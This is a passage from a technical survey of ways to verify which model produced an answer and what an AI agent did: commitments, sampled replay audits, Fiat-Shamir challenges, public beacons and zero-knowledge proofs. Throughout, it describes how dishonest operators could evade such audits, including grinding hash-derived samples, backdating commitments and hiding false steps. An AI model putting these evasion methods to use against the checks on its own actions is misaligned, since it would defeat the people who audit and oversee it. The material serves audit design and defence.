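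Liu also compared the design with one based on SVIP, an earlier scheme in which the verifier requests internal values only after the service has answered. All 11 substitutes passed the SVIP-style check, but Liu's verifier rejected them all. Both used the same threshold for each model, so Liu attributes the difference to the earlier commitment. Recording and committing added at most 2.1 per cent to the computing time when the server handled 32 requests together, but 18.5 per cent when it handled one.

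These results are good but support only a narrow claim. Liu did not test declared models above 9 billion parameters or fully retrained substitutes. The method also needs a published autoencoder for the declared model. The commitment doesn't prove that the recorded features came from the customer's text. Like the fingerprints of Ong and colleagues, the features are evidence of which model processed a text but not of who chose its words. An agent's long context may also differ greatly from the 96 test prompts, so the reference values would probably need remeasuring.

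The research centre CCSD (2026) and the software developer LambdaClass announced *CommitLLM*, a protocol for open models, in April. The provider answers on its usual GPUs and returns a receipt that commits to the intermediate values, the prompt, the settings, the sampling randomness and the number of tokens. The verifier later chooses token positions and layers, and the provider opens the corresponding values. The verifier then checks these values by recomputing them directly on an ordinary processor.

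Most of a model's work consists of multiplying matrices, and Freivalds found a way in the 1970s to check a product without repeating the multiplication. To test the claim that $Y=WX$, the verifier picks a secret random vector $r$, computes $r^{\top}W$ once in advance, and checks whether

$$(r^{\top}W)\,X=r^{\top}Y$$

A wrong product almost never passes if the provider doesn't know $r$. A third party that distrusts the first verifier can test the same opened values with its own secret vector, if someone has kept those values.

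Other parts of the computation get weaker checks. *Attention*, which relates each token to the ones before it, gives slightly different results on different GPUs, so the verifier accepts small deviations. A routine audit also checks only a sample of the values the model stored for earlier tokens, while a deep audit opens all of them. The sampling matters for agents because the stored values represent the entire context, which is usually the largest part of a step.

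LambdaClass reports that recording slows generation by 12 to 14 per cent, not counting the work of building the commitment. For Llama 70B, CCSD reports that a routine audit takes 1.3 milliseconds per token, and LambdaClass reports that a full audit of one token takes about 10 milliseconds. If the higher figure also held for long contexts, checking all 40,000 tokens that an agent wrote over 200 steps would take less than seven minutes. According to LambdaClass, the main overheads are storing the intermediate values until the audit period ends and sending them to the verifier. CommitLLM is still a prototype. A formal proof of its protocol is unfinished, and LambdaClass has measured the corrected version of the replay on only two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

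The scheme in *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) has the lowest overhead. The provider commits to a model's intermediate values using polynomials arranged in a tree, and the verifier opens selected layers without a GPU. For LLaMA2, this adds 0.97 per cent of the inference time for the provider and 0.12 per cent for the verifier. But an opening shows only that a value belongs to the commitment. Baser and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't establish where the value came from, so the computation itself still needs to be checked.

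### Checking suspicious steps first

A verifier that can make only a few checks may want to sample some parts more often than others. Baser and colleagues favour the layers they consider most important to the output. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) looks for unusual steps in *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model, often on a customer's data.

At every training step, the provider records the model's error and how far the weights moved. It commits to these figures and to the state of the training, and it saves the full state at regular intervals. Once the provider has fixed the whole record, the auditor ranks the steps by how unusual their figures are. It takes about 80 per cent of its sample from the most unusual 15 per cent of steps and the rest at random from the other steps. To check a step, the auditor loads the last state saved before it and repeats the training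 up to that step. The step passes if the results match bit for bit, however unusual its figures are, and fails otherwise.

In a run of 200 steps, the top group contains 30. If $k$ steps are false, $k_H$ of them are in the top group, and the auditor draws $s_H$ steps from that group and $s_R$ from the rest, its chance of drawing a false one is

$$P=1-\frac{\binom{30-k_H}{s_H}}{\binom{30}{s_H}}\cdot\frac{\binom{200-s_H-k}{s_R}}{\binom{200-s_H}{s_R}}$$

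Suppose a trace contains five false steps and the verifier samples ten steps, eight from the top group and two from the rest. The chance of sampling at least one false step is 64 per cent if three of the false steps are in the top group, but only 5 per cent if none are. Ordinary random sampling gives 22.8 per cent.

Xia and colleagues found both situations in tests with a 7-billion-parameter model. When they quadrupled the learning rate at five steps, the top group contained three of the five altered steps in every run. The auditor would need 19 samples for a 90 per cent chance of drawing an altered step, instead of 74 with ordinary sampling. When they skipped five weight updates instead, the top group contained none of them in two runs, where the auditor would need 92 samples, and one in the third, where the auditor would need 33.

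Xia and colleagues measured the effect on audit time with a smaller model and 100 training steps. For false learning rates at five and ten steps, targeted sampling reduced the median time by 49 and 67 per cent respectively. For skipped updates, it increased the median time by 38 per cent. They chose the sample sizes knowing where the false steps were, which a real auditor wouldn't know. The reductions therefore show what could be achieved with a good signal, but an auditor couldn't count on them in advance.

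In a complete trial on the 7-billion-parameter model, the auditor drew ten of 100 steps and caught one of three planted falsifications, a report that the weights hadn't changed when they had. It stopped after checking eight of the ten, which required replaying 34 steps and took 145 seconds, or 40 per cent of the training time. The provider also had to use repeatable arithmetic throughout. This and the recording together made training 13 to 50 per cent slower, depending on the length of the training texts.

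An agent's step is easier to isolate than a training step because the recorded context takes the place of the saved state. The verifier could give priority to steps that had an outside effect, such as a payment or an email. If 12 of 200 steps had such an effect, it could check all 12 and ten of the other 188 at random. It would then catch any false step among the 12, and would have a 5.3 per cent chance of catching a single false step among the others.

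This leaves a weakness similar to that of the anchors, because a payment step can pass even if it depends on a supplier ranking that the operator rewrote earlier. Other signals, such as response times, usually come from the operator, who can make them look normal. Part of the sample must therefore still be random, and that part must be large enough to be useful when the signal fails.

### Sampling whole requests

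A provider has to cheat often to save much money, so *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) samples whole requests. For every answer, the provider commits to the logits from which it chose the tokens. The auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's. After receiving an answer, it identifies itself and demands proof of how far the committed logits are from those of a full-precision reference model. The provider can prove this without revealing the model.

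Each check may be quite weak. Suppose a provider cheats on a share $\alpha$ of requests and a check detects a false one with probability $d$. To have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the cheating, the auditor needs

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha d)}$$

requests. If the provider cheats on 10 per cent of requests and the check detects only 1 per cent of false answers, this comes to about 3,000, however many requests the provider handles in total. In tests with four models, the check detected between 1.3 and 10.3 per cent of answers from versions with reduced precision, and between 42 and 99 per cent of answers from a smaller model.

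To protect honest providers, Guo and colleagues suggest rejecting a provider only if at least four of 3,000 audited requests in a day look false. They estimate that the chance of wrongly rejecting an honest provider is at most one in ten million. That figure depends on an estimated false-alarm rate of at most one in 100,000 per request, which they extrapolated from a few thousand tests that produced no false alarms. A provider that cheats on 10 per cent of requests has at least a 30 per cent chance of being rejected each day, so it is very unlikely to go a month without being rejected.

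Recording and committing reduced the number of requests the servers could handle by 1 per cent or less. The audits need much more computing time because the prototype runs the reference model inside a protected area of an ordinary processor, which takes 400 to 900 times as long as answering on a GPU. At that rate, 3,000 audits use as much computing time as 1.2 to 2.7 million ordinary requests. That is negligible for a provider with billions of requests a day, but out of proportion for a company whose agents make 10,000 model calls.

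Guo and colleagues assume that the provider wants to save money, cheats on at least 10 per cent of requests and can't recognise the auditor. An operator that rewrites one action in a run doesn't fit these assumptions. Even if it falsified one step in every 200-step run, it would be cheating on only 0.5 per cent of steps. At the same 1 per cent detection rate, the auditor would need about 60,000 requests.

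### What an opened agent step reveals

All of these designs check model calls or training runs. Agents add a complication because each step's context normally includes the earlier steps. If the harness never shortens the context, the context of step $i$ contains every action and tool response from steps 1 to $i-1$, so opening step 150 also reveals the 149 steps before it.

The highest of $s$ different numbers drawn at random from 1 to $N$ is, on average,

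$$\frac{s\,(N+1)}{s+1}$$

If ten steps are sampled from 200, the last one is, on average, at about step 183. The verifier therefore sees an average of 91 per cent of the run, although it asked for only 5 per cent of the steps. The chance that all ten fall in the first half is less than one in a thousand, so an operator can't rely on sampling to keep most of the run private.

Checking a random sample doesn't much reduce the data the verifier needs. If each of 200 steps adds 500 tokens, the final transcript has 100,000 tokens, or about 400 kilobytes. If every entry in the Merkle tree contains the full context for its step, the ten opened contexts average about 50,000 tokens each and total about 2 megabytes, five times the size of the transcript. The operator can avoid this repetition by storing each step only once, but the verifier still needs every step before the last one it checks.

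The full check also takes less computation than running the model separately on ten contexts, which means reading about 500,000 tokens. One parallel pass over the final transcript reads 100,000 tokens and tests the model's choices at all 200 steps. A verifier could stop its pass at step 183 and check only the ten steps it drew, but this would reduce the tokens read by only 9 per cent. With an exact check, checking only those ten steps would also reduce the chance of catching a single false step from 100 per cent to 5 per cent.

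The repeated history also helps the verifier find entries that the operator changed after the run. If the operator changes the action in entry 120 but leaves later contexts alone, the context of step 183 won't match the entry. If the operator changes the later contexts too, the model may no longer produce the recorded actions when the verifier runs it on the changed contexts.

### When sampling steps still saves work

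This reasoning fails if the harness replaces old history with a summary. Suppose it does so after every 50 steps and the summary contains no complete steps. Ten random openings then reveal about 67 per cent of the run on average, instead of 91 per cent. The verifier needs one pass for each of the four sections, instead of a single pass, and also has to check the model calls that wrote the summaries. A harness that removes the model's earlier reasoning from later contexts causes a similar problem.

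Sampling also helps when running the tools takes most of the time. If each step runs a set of software tests that takes ten minutes, repeating all 200 steps takes 33 hours, while repeating ten takes an hour and 40 minutes. The verifier must first restore the files to their state before each chosen step. If the operator saved a copy every five steps, as the provider did in Xia and colleagues' trial, the verifier repeats an average of three steps per check, including the chosen one, and the ten checks take about five hours.

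A third exception is a run that delegates work to other agents with separate contexts. Suppose a main agent takes 20 steps and delegates the rest to 18 helpers that take ten steps each. If the main agent's context contains only the helpers' final reports, ten random openings reveal about 51 of the 200 steps on average. Sampling then keeps most of the run private and reduces the amount of data. But the operator has to commit to every helper's trace, because the verifier can't sample steps from a trace it doesn't know about.

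### Drawing runs instead of steps

Most verifiers still can't check every run when an operator has thousands. If the contexts keep their full history, it makes sense to draw whole runs at random and check every step in each with a single pass. Suppose the operator falsified one step in each of 10 per cent of its runs. Checking 29 complete runs gives a 95 per cent chance of finding a false step, again assuming an exact check. Checking ten random steps in each of those 29 runs gives a chance of only about 14 per cent. It also saves little work, because the last of the ten steps is usually near the end of the run and the verifier has to process almost everything before it. If only 1 per cent of runs contain a false step, the verifier needs to check 299 complete runs for the same 95 per cent chance.

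An operator could leave out bad runs unless it commits to all of its runs before the sample is drawn, preferably under numbers it assigned before they started. Even if it does, the result describes the operator's runs in general, so a customer who disputes one payment needs a check of the run that made it. With a full history, that check can cover all 200 steps.

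## Replacing the verifier's challenge with a hash or a public beacon

Someone who receives the result of a random check years later has to trust the verifier's claim that the operator couldn't predict the sample. To avoid this, the operator can compute the challenge by hashing its own commitment. Anyone can then check the resulting file, but a dishonest operator can easily cheat when the sample is small.

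### How a hash takes the verifier's place

Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed the method in 1986 for proving identity and signing documents. In the *Fiat-Shamir transform*, a hash of everything the prover has said so far replaces the verifier's random challenge. For the 200-step run, it could work as follows:

1. The operator builds a Merkle tree over the 200 entries.
2. It hashes the root together with its claim and uses the result as a seed.
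3. It hashes the seed with 1, then with 2, 3 and so on, and turns each result into a step number between 1 and 200. It skips repeats and stops when it has ten steps.
4. It puts the claim, the root and the ten opened entries with their paths into a file.

Anyone can recompute the ten step numbers from the root and check the entries, so the file is self-contained and nobody has to trust a verifier's choice of questions. The operator can't keep a convenient sample and edit the rest of the trace, because any edit changes the root and therefore the sample.

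The transform works only if the verifier's messages are random numbers that the prover is allowed to see. The earlier test for graphs with different structures doesn't qualify, because its verifier has to keep its choice secret.

### Trying again until the sample fits

The operator can compute the sample in private. If the sample contains a false step, the operator can change a random number in one of the entries to get a new root and a new sample, and repeat this until the sample contains only true steps. Cryptographers call this *grinding*. Nobody else sees the discarded roots, and the final file doesn't show how many attempts the operator made.

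If a commitment escapes detection with probability $q$ and the attempts are independent, the operator needs an average of

$$\frac{1}{q}$$

attempts. Its chance of success within $t$ attempts is $1-(1-q)^t$. For a cryptographic proof with a soundness error of $2^{-128}$, the average is about $3\times10^{38}$ attempts, which nobody can carry out. The transform is therefore well suited to such proofs. For a sample of agent steps, $q$ is the chance of drawing no false step, and it is usually far too large.

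| Steps opened, out of 200 | Average attempts with 1 false step | Average attempts with 10 false steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05 | 1.7 |
| 51 | 1.3 | 21 |
| 90 | 1.8 | 479 |
| 183 | 12 | 1.15 trillion |
| 199 | 200 | Cannot succeed |

A verifier that draws 51 steps at random has a 95 per cent chance of catching an operator with ten false steps. If the operator derives the sample from a hash instead, it can retry until the sample misses all ten, which takes about 21 attempts. Each attempt takes little more than recomputing the eight hashes on one path of the tree and deriving the new sample, so the whole search takes well under a second.

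To force at least $2^{40}$ attempts (about 1.1 trillion) when ten steps are false, the verifier needs the file to open 183 of the 200 entries. Even that isn't very safe, since a machine making a million attempts a second would finish in about 13 days. If only one step is false, no partial sample forces more than 200 attempts on average, because even opening 199 entries leaves a 1 in 200 chance of missing it.

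Lim and Yong carried out this attack on their own protocol, which samples chunks of a single model call. They used GPT-2, whose computation has 25 chunks to sample from. They falsified one value on the boundary between two chunks, which made both chunks false, and then committed to new versions of that boundary until the sample missed both chunks. They ran 200 trials for each sample size.

| Chunks sampled, out of 25 | Chance of drawing a false chunk | Expected attempts ($1/q$) | Measured average | Most attempts in any trial |
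|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | 1.09 | 1.11 | 3 |
| 3 | 23.0% | 1.30 | 1.35 | 5 |
| 5 | 36.7% | 1.58 | 1.64 | 6 |
| 10 | 65.0% | 2.86 | 3.00 | 16 |

The measured averages differ from $1/q$ by no more than chance would produce in 200 trials. Each attempt took about 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop, because the attacker didn't have to rerun the model. The longest search, with ten chunks sampled, took about 0.2 seconds.

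Lim and Yong also kept one commitment fixed and drew samples from 2,000 different outside challenges. Samples of ten chunks missed both false chunks in 33.9 per cent of cases, close to the 35 per cent that the formula predicts. An outside challenge therefore reduces this attacker's chance of success from near certainty to about one in three.

### Making each attempt expensive

*Uncheatable grid computing* (Du, Jia and colleagues, 2004) addressed the same problem in projects that distribute a large calculation among many computers. A participant receives a list of inputs and has to compute a result for each, but might compute only some and make up the rest. In the proposed scheme, the participant commits to all its results in a Merkle tree, and the project's supervisor checks a random sample.

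In a non-interactive version, a hash of the root determines the sample. A participant who has computed half the results can then keep changing the made-up ones until the sample misses them all. The remedy is a hash so slow to compute that this search takes more work than the participant avoided.

For example, suppose the list has a million inputs, the participant has computed results for half of them, and the sample contains 20 inputs. The chance that all 20 results are genuine is about one in a million, so the search needs about a million attempts. If each attempt takes as long as computing one result, the search takes about twice as long as computing the half million results the participant skipped.

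This works because the participant cheats to save computation and has to skip a lot of it to save much. An operator who rewrites one action in a 200-step run isn't trying to save computation and needs only one false step. With ten samples, that operator needs 1.05 attempts on average to draw a sample that misses the false step. If the false step gains the operator 10,000 dollars, each attempt would have to cost about 9,500 dollars to make the search unprofitable. An honest operator would also have to pay that amount for every run, as would anyone who recomputed the sample to check the file.

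### Allowing for attempts in advance

A designer can also assume that the prover will make a huge number of attempts, and choose a sample large enough to withstand them. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, does this for customers of closed models. The provider publishes a commitment to its model. For each answer, it then proves, without revealing the weights, that it holds a record of a matching computation. The proof covers only a sample of that computation, and the provider derives the sample from a hash as follows:

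1. The provider commits to the record of the computation, the tokens, and a list of the parts of the computation with their costs.
2. It hashes these commitments together with the request, the full visible answer and the other public details of the claim.
3. It uses the hash to draw samples from three pools: the computation for reading the input, the computation for generating the answer, and the generated tokens.
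4. It proves that every sampled part passes its check.

In the two computation pools, the chance of drawing a part is proportional to the computation it requires, so a provider can't declare thousands of small parts to make a large one less likely to be drawn. The pools are separate because samples from a single pool could fall almost entirely on a long prompt. With a prompt of 10,000 tokens and an answer of 500, generating the answer takes only about 5 per cent of the computation, so a provider could use a less computationally demanding model for the entire answer and almost all samples would miss it.

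Let $\sigma$ be the share of a pool that is false, $k$ the number of samples from it and $Q$ the number of attempts. The chance that any attempt produces a sample without a false part is at most

$$Q\,(1-\sigma)^k$$

Song allows for $2^{64}$ attempts over the life of the service, including abandoned proofs and repeated commitments, and wants a total error of at most $2^{-40}$. Song reserves half of that error for other ways the proof could fail. Catching a pool that is at least half false then takes 105 samples per pool, or 315 in all. Catching one that is at least 10 per cent false takes 2,073 in all, and proving takes about 6.6 times as long.

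The proof contains many challenges after sampling, each derived from a hash of the previous challenge and the new message. A provider with an unfavourable sample could keep it and grind one of these later stages, searching for a lucky value. Song therefore limits the chance of escape at every stage, which requires drawing challenges from a set of about $2^{192}$ values, since $2^{128}$ would be too few. A proof-checking program has verified the counting argument, including the result that 104 samples per pool would not be enough. The theorem still depends on assumptions about the hash functions and on the actual proof system matching its description.

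A threshold of one half is very high for an agent. Song overstates the risk in writing that a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still be accepted. If 49 per cent of a pool were false, a sample of 105 would miss every false part with a probability of only about $2^{-102}$. With $2^{64}$ attempts, a provider could hope to hide false parts making up about a third of a pool. But if only one part in 200 is false, the sample misses it 59 per cent of the time, so the provider needs about 1.7 attempts on average. Lowering the threshold to one part in 200 would take about 14,500 samples per pool, so checking every step of a 200-step run would be simpler.

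Song's guarantee excludes small changes to the output and providers that keep choosing new random numbers until the model writes what they want. An operator could do the same with an agent, repeating step 120 until the model approves a payment, and then honestly prove that attempt. The design requires a random number from the customer in every request, which prevents the provider from reusing an old answer but not from retrying until it gets the answer it wants.

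*FlashProve-Next* also has a mode in which the seed comes from outside. It allows for only $2^{30}$ attempts and accepts an error of $2^{-20}$, which reduces the total to 153 samples. Nearly two thirds of the reduction comes from allowing for fewer attempts and the rest from the weaker error bound. In this mode, Song produced an 8-megabyte proof for the small model Qwen3-0.6B in about seven and a half minutes on a GPU.

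### What the hash has to cover

A prover can also cheat if the hash leaves out part of the claim. Suppose an operator chooses the sample by hashing only the root of its trace, and the sample includes step 57, which breaks version 3 of the company's policy but complies with version 2. The operator can write "version 2" in the file. The root and the sample stay the same, and all the opened steps pass. If the hash had included the policy version, changing the version would have produced a new sample.

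In *VRMaaS*, Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) call a Fiat-Shamir transform *weak* if its hash is incomplete. They study services that run *reward models*, which score other models' answers and are often used in training. In their scheme, before deriving any challenge, the provider hashes its commitments and earlier messages, together with identifiers for the request, the model, the verifier's software and the numerical settings.

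They also tested what happens when a valid proof doesn't cover these details. They made generic proofs of computation for two very small models, then changed the proofs or the information that accompanied them. The verifier detected changes to the proof and the score. But it still accepted the proof when they substituted the request, the settings, the model commitment or the verifier's identifier, reordered the proof's parts, or presented an old proof as new. A reduced version of their own system rejected all eight kinds of change. The full system, tested on models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, rejected all 13 attacks at each size and accepted the valid proof.

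Hashing an identifier ties the proof to that identifier but doesn't show that the identifier describes the real input. The proof in *VRMaaS* starts from numbers that the model has derived from the text, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove that those numbers came from the prompt and answer named in the request. A provider could therefore name one prompt and run the computation on another. For an agent, the check has to begin with the recorded context.

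Even a complete hash gives only a conditional guarantee. The usual security arguments treat the hash as a perfectly random function, and cryptographers have recently shown that some proof systems can accept false statements when they use a real hash function.

### Letting a beacon draw the sample

A public beacon provides a challenge that the operator can't compute in advance and that a stranger can check later. It is most useful when an operator has too many runs for anyone to check them all. Suppose an operator has 10,000 runs from September and the verifier wants to check 29 of them in full. If 10 per cent of the runs contain a false step, the chance that the sample misses all of these runs is about 4.7 per cent. With a hash of its own root, the operator would need about 21 attempts to find such a sample. With a beacon, it gets only one attempt:

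1. The operator commits to the complete list of runs and their traces, and sends the root and its claim to an independent recorder.
2. The recorder publishes them with the time of receipt.
3. The parties wait for the first beacon value after that time.
4. Anyone can hash the beacon value with the root to get the seed, and derive the 29 run numbers from it.

Xia and colleagues specify a similar order of steps for their training audits, using the first value from the drand beacon after the recorded time, though their main prototype drew its random numbers locally. Lim and Yong's software can accept an outside challenge, but they leave the recording service and a production beacon to whoever deploys it.

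The rule that only one commitment counts has to apply to each *obligation*, meaning each thing the operator has to account for, such as all runs from September or one customer's order. In the example, choosing among 20 registered versions would raise the operator's chance of escaping from 4.7 to 62 per cent, even if each version had its own session number. An honest operator may still need to register again after a technical fault, so Lim and Yong suggest tying every retry to the original request.

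Someone other than the operator has to record when the root was committed. Otherwise, the operator could wait for the beacon value, try different roots until it found a suitable one, and give it an earlier time. A dishonest recorder could make the same attack possible by signing a false time. Publishing the root on a public blockchain, as Bindschaedler and colleagues do with their event logs, makes such backdating much harder. Their rule that the earlier of two competing values counts would also settle which commitment is valid.

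The operator must not be able to choose the beacon value either. A beacon that publishes every three seconds produces 28,800 values a day, and in the example, more than 1,300 of them would give a sample without a false run. The parties therefore have to agree on the beacon and the rule for choosing its value before the operator commits. They also have to trust that nobody at the beacon reveals a value early. Drand spreads this trust across several participants, who produce each value jointly so that a few dishonest ones can't predict it.

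An operator who gets an unfavourable sample may never publish the file. Someone therefore has to check the recorder's list for commitments without a result and count them as failed audits once a deadline has passed, as with any refusal to open an entry.

For a stranger to check the audit later, the file needs to contain:

- the full claim, including the obligation, the declared model and settings, the policy version, the number of runs and the rule for drawing the sample;
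- the root, with the recorder's signed statement of when it arrived;
- evidence that this was the first commitment for the obligation;
- the beacon value, its number in the beacon's sequence and the beacon's signature;
- the 29 selected traces with their paths to the root, and everything needed to repeat the checks on them, including access to the declared model.

Evidence that no earlier commitment exists is the hardest to provide. A signature shows that the recorder received this root, but it doesn't show that the recorder received no other root for September. The recorder therefore has to publish its complete list in a form that it can't later change, and someone has to preserve that list for as long as the file may be needed.

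A beacon removes the advantage of repeated attempts, but a small sample is still unlikely to include a rare false run. If only one of the 10,000 runs is false, a sample of 29 has a 0.29 per cent chance of including it. If the operator supplies cryptographic proofs for the selected runs instead of full traces, the challenges inside those proofs can safely come from a hash, as long as the proofs' soundness error is negligible.

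## Succinct proofs and hardware attestation

A *succinct proof* is a short cryptographic proof that a computation was done correctly, and checking it is much faster than redoing the computation. If an operator attached one to every model call, anyone, including a court, could reliably check the calls years later without the model's weights, a matching GPU or the operator's help. But producing a proof takes tens to hundreds of times as much computation as the original call, and the proof usually covers a slightly different model from the one that normally serves users.

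### How a model call becomes a proof

The prover first rewrites the model call as equations between whole numbers. Matrix multiplication needs only sums and products, but other functions, such as the exponential inside attention, are awkward to write this way. For those functions, a table fixed in advance lists every allowed pair of input and output, and the prover shows that each pair it used is in the table. The prover then computes and commits to a value for every quantity in the equations, including the model's intermediate results.

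The verifier still has to check billions of equations without reading them all. As Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, most provers for large language models rely on the *sumcheck protocol*, which checks a sum of $2^n$ terms in $n$ short rounds. Number the terms in binary, so that each one is the value of a polynomial $f$ at a point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. The prover claims that

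$$\sum_{x_1,\dots,x_n\in\{0,1\}} f(x_1,\dots,x_n)=v$$

They check the claim as follows:

1. The prover sends a polynomial $g_1(X)$, which should equal the sum over $x_2,\dots,x_n$ with $X$ in place of $x_1$.
2. The verifier checks that $g_1(0)+g_1(1)=v$ and picks a random number $r_1$. The prover now has to show that the remaining sum, with $x_1=r_1$, equals $g_1(r_1)$.
3. They repeat this for the other variables until only the single value $f(r_1,\dots,r_n)$ remains, which the verifier checks against the commitment.

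If $v$ is false, the prover has to send a false polynomial in the first round. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points, so a random challenge almost always leaves the prover with another false claim to defend. If the verifier draws its challenges from $|F|$ values, the soundness error is at most

$$\frac{nd}{|F|}$$

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) draws these challenges from about $2^{124}$ values. For a billion terms and degree 2, the bound is about $3\times10^{-36}$. It does not depend on how many terms are false, unlike the chance that a random sample misses an error. Solberg puts the error of the whole interactive protocol at $2^{-103}$. If the challenges are derived from a hash, a cheating prover who made $2^{64}$ attempts to get favourable ones ("grinding") would therefore succeed with a probability of only about $2^{-39}$.

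The equations hold only modulo a prime number, much as a clock counts hours modulo 12, so a wrong total that differs from the right one by exactly the prime would pass. Solberg's prime is close to $2^{31}$, and a single sum inside a model can reach $2^{29}$ or $2^{30}$, so the design limits both sides of every equation to values below the prime.

### Which model the proof covers

Most systems, including Lim and Yong's, prove an integer version of the model. Solberg found that the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original on the most likely token at 86.3 per cent of positions in Wikipedia text. If positions were independent, a 20-token action would come out the same about 5 per cent of the time. Tool calls are probably more predictable than encyclopedia articles, so agreement may be higher for an agent. The integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the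 originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, so they are about as capable, although their outputs can differ.

An operator therefore has to run its agent on the integer version from the start. Otherwise, the integer version may later choose a different action, and then an honest operator can't prove what its agent did. Song makes this objection to such systems in general, and adds that a failed proof can reveal something about a closed model's hidden values. Song instead proposes checking each sampled operation against its actual floating-point inputs, with a limit on rounding error.

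A proof also depends on which weights the prover committed to. If the model is open, anyone can recompute Solberg's commitment from the published weights, but if it is closed, the commitment shows only that the provider used the same weights each time. Xia and colleagues cite work showing that a provider can choose weights that make a large network behave like a much smaller one and still produce a valid proof.

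Systems differ in how much of an answer they cover. Solberg's proof covers every generated token, the stopping rule, and random sampling from a fixed seed. According to Solberg, Anthropic's FlashProve checks one token by default, doesn't check sampling, and accepts an answer that the provider cut short as if it were complete. If the answer came from an agent, the missing part could be a request for human approval.

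### What proofs cost

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves a whole generated sequence at once instead of making a new proof for each token. The table gives the figures from Lagrange Labs' *DeepProve* documentation, alongside Solberg's for a much larger model.

| System | Model | Tokens | Prover's hardware | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
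| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 512 | 24-core CPU server, 504 GB of memory | 7.6 min | 10.7 MiB | 1.3 s |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | 512 | Same | 19 min | 27 MiB | 4.3 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 1.5 min | 134.8 MiB | 19 s |

The documentation's times correspond to 67 and 27 tokens per minute. The paper reports 174 and 86, and 1,855 when many machines share the work. These rates depend on the machine and on when timing starts. Xia and colleagues repeated a Gemma 3 test on 24 processor threads and got 57 tokens per minute, close to the 64 the developers reported for a similar machine. But DeepProve starts timing after it has run the integer model and recorded the intermediate values. The whole job, including those steps, took 27 minutes, or 19 tokens per minute.

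Memory is another limit. When Xia and colleagues ran DeepProve on a GPU, raising the length from 64 to 1,024 tokens increased the main memory it needed from 60 to 260 gigabytes. The proof grew much less, from 12.7 to 18.1 megabytes. DeepProve couldn't prove a 7-billion-parameter model on any configuration they tried. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately and reports about 6.9 kilobytes of proof per layer at GPT-2's width.

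Proving short calls takes more time per token than proving long ones. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) used DeepProve on two sizes of GPT-2 and found that proving 32 tokens took only about 1.8 times as long as proving 4. An operator with many short steps could therefore save time by proving them together.

*OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) builds proofs from reusable parts, one for each kind of operation in a model, so a new model needs a new arrangement of parts instead of a new proof system. The proofs are non-interactive, so a verifier can check them without any further exchange with the prover. Yang and colleagues report smaller proofs and verification that takes less computation than in earlier systems, but they describe the efficiency only as competitive with the best interactive systems.

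Non-interactive proofs matter to third parties such as courts, but the code published for a protocol doesn't always produce them. The zkLLM system can prove an inference by a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof of less than 200 kilobytes. However, the version of its code that Xia and colleagues tested was interactive, so its output wouldn't convince a court. A fault in that code also made it accept a proof after the values of the weights had been altered, and a court relying on the code would be exposed to the same fault.

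The largest model so far is Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion for each token. Solberg reports that FlashProve handles about 111 tokens per second for this model on one H100 GPU, in batches of 24 windows of 1,024 tokens, and that a proof is about 18.8 megabytes. The company Attestable claims 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100. Its proofs are under 8 MiB and take less than a second to check, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. That would beat Sable on speed, proof size and verification time, but Attestable calls its results early and hasn't named the proof system or said how much memory the prover needs.

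### An estimate for 200 steps

Nobody in these studies has proved a whole agent run, but Solberg's measurements allow a rough estimate. Suppose an agent uses the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, and the harness limits each step to 4,096 tokens, including the action. Proving 200 such steps separately would take about 5.1 hours on one GPU and cost about $13 at the prices Solberg uses. The proofs would total about 26 GiB and take 63 minutes to check on one processor core.

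Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, so a verifier with the weights and the same GPU could replay all 200 steps in six to eight minutes. For an open model, replay is therefore quicker than checking the proofs on one core. The proofs help a verifier who has no GPU that can run the model, or who needs an exact result without depending on a GPU. They don't suit a closed model, because each proof reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs, or 100 runs of this length, would give the weights away.

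If the harness never shortens the context, a single proof of the final transcript could cover every step. At the speed Solberg measured for 16,384 tokens, proving a 100,000-token transcript would take about 40 minutes. The actual time would be longer because attention computation grows with the square of the transcript's length. The proof would also have to distinguish tokens the model wrote from tokens that tools returned. Proving only a random sample of layers, as Lim and Yong do, takes less computation but can miss a single incorrectly computed layer.

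### Small tools and policy checks

Proofs are much closer to practical use for the small programs around a model than for the model itself. Suppose a policy allows payments of up to 10,000 dollars to 1,024 approved suppliers. To prove that a payment complied, the operator must show that the amount is within the limit and that the supplier's name is in a Merkle tree of approved suppliers, a check that takes ten hashes. By contrast, Solberg's prover must commit to about 600 billion values for a single sequence of 16,384 tokens.

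The policy check already uses integers, so the proof covers the same rule that the system applied, not an integer substitute for it. An example from machine learning gives an idea of the time and space a proof needs. Xia and colleagues proved one training step of a model with just 17 parameters in 0.1 seconds on a processor, and the 3.5-kilobyte proof took 0.15 milliseconds to check.

If the payment and the list are public, the verifier can repeat the check. A proof is useful when the operator wants to keep the amount or the suppliers secret, or when a program on a blockchain has to verify the result with little computation. Grigor and colleagues point out that such proofs cover one run of a fixed program, whereas an agent combines models, tools and sometimes people. The verifier therefore also has to confirm that the payment in the policy proof is the one in the committed trace and the one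 the bank received.

### Proofs for one named verifier

A *designated-verifier proof* convinces only the verifier the prover names. That verifier holds a secret key that it could have used to forge an equally convincing proof of a false claim, so nobody else has reason to believe the proof. An operator may want this so that a customer can check a confidential run but can't use the proof to convince a competitor.

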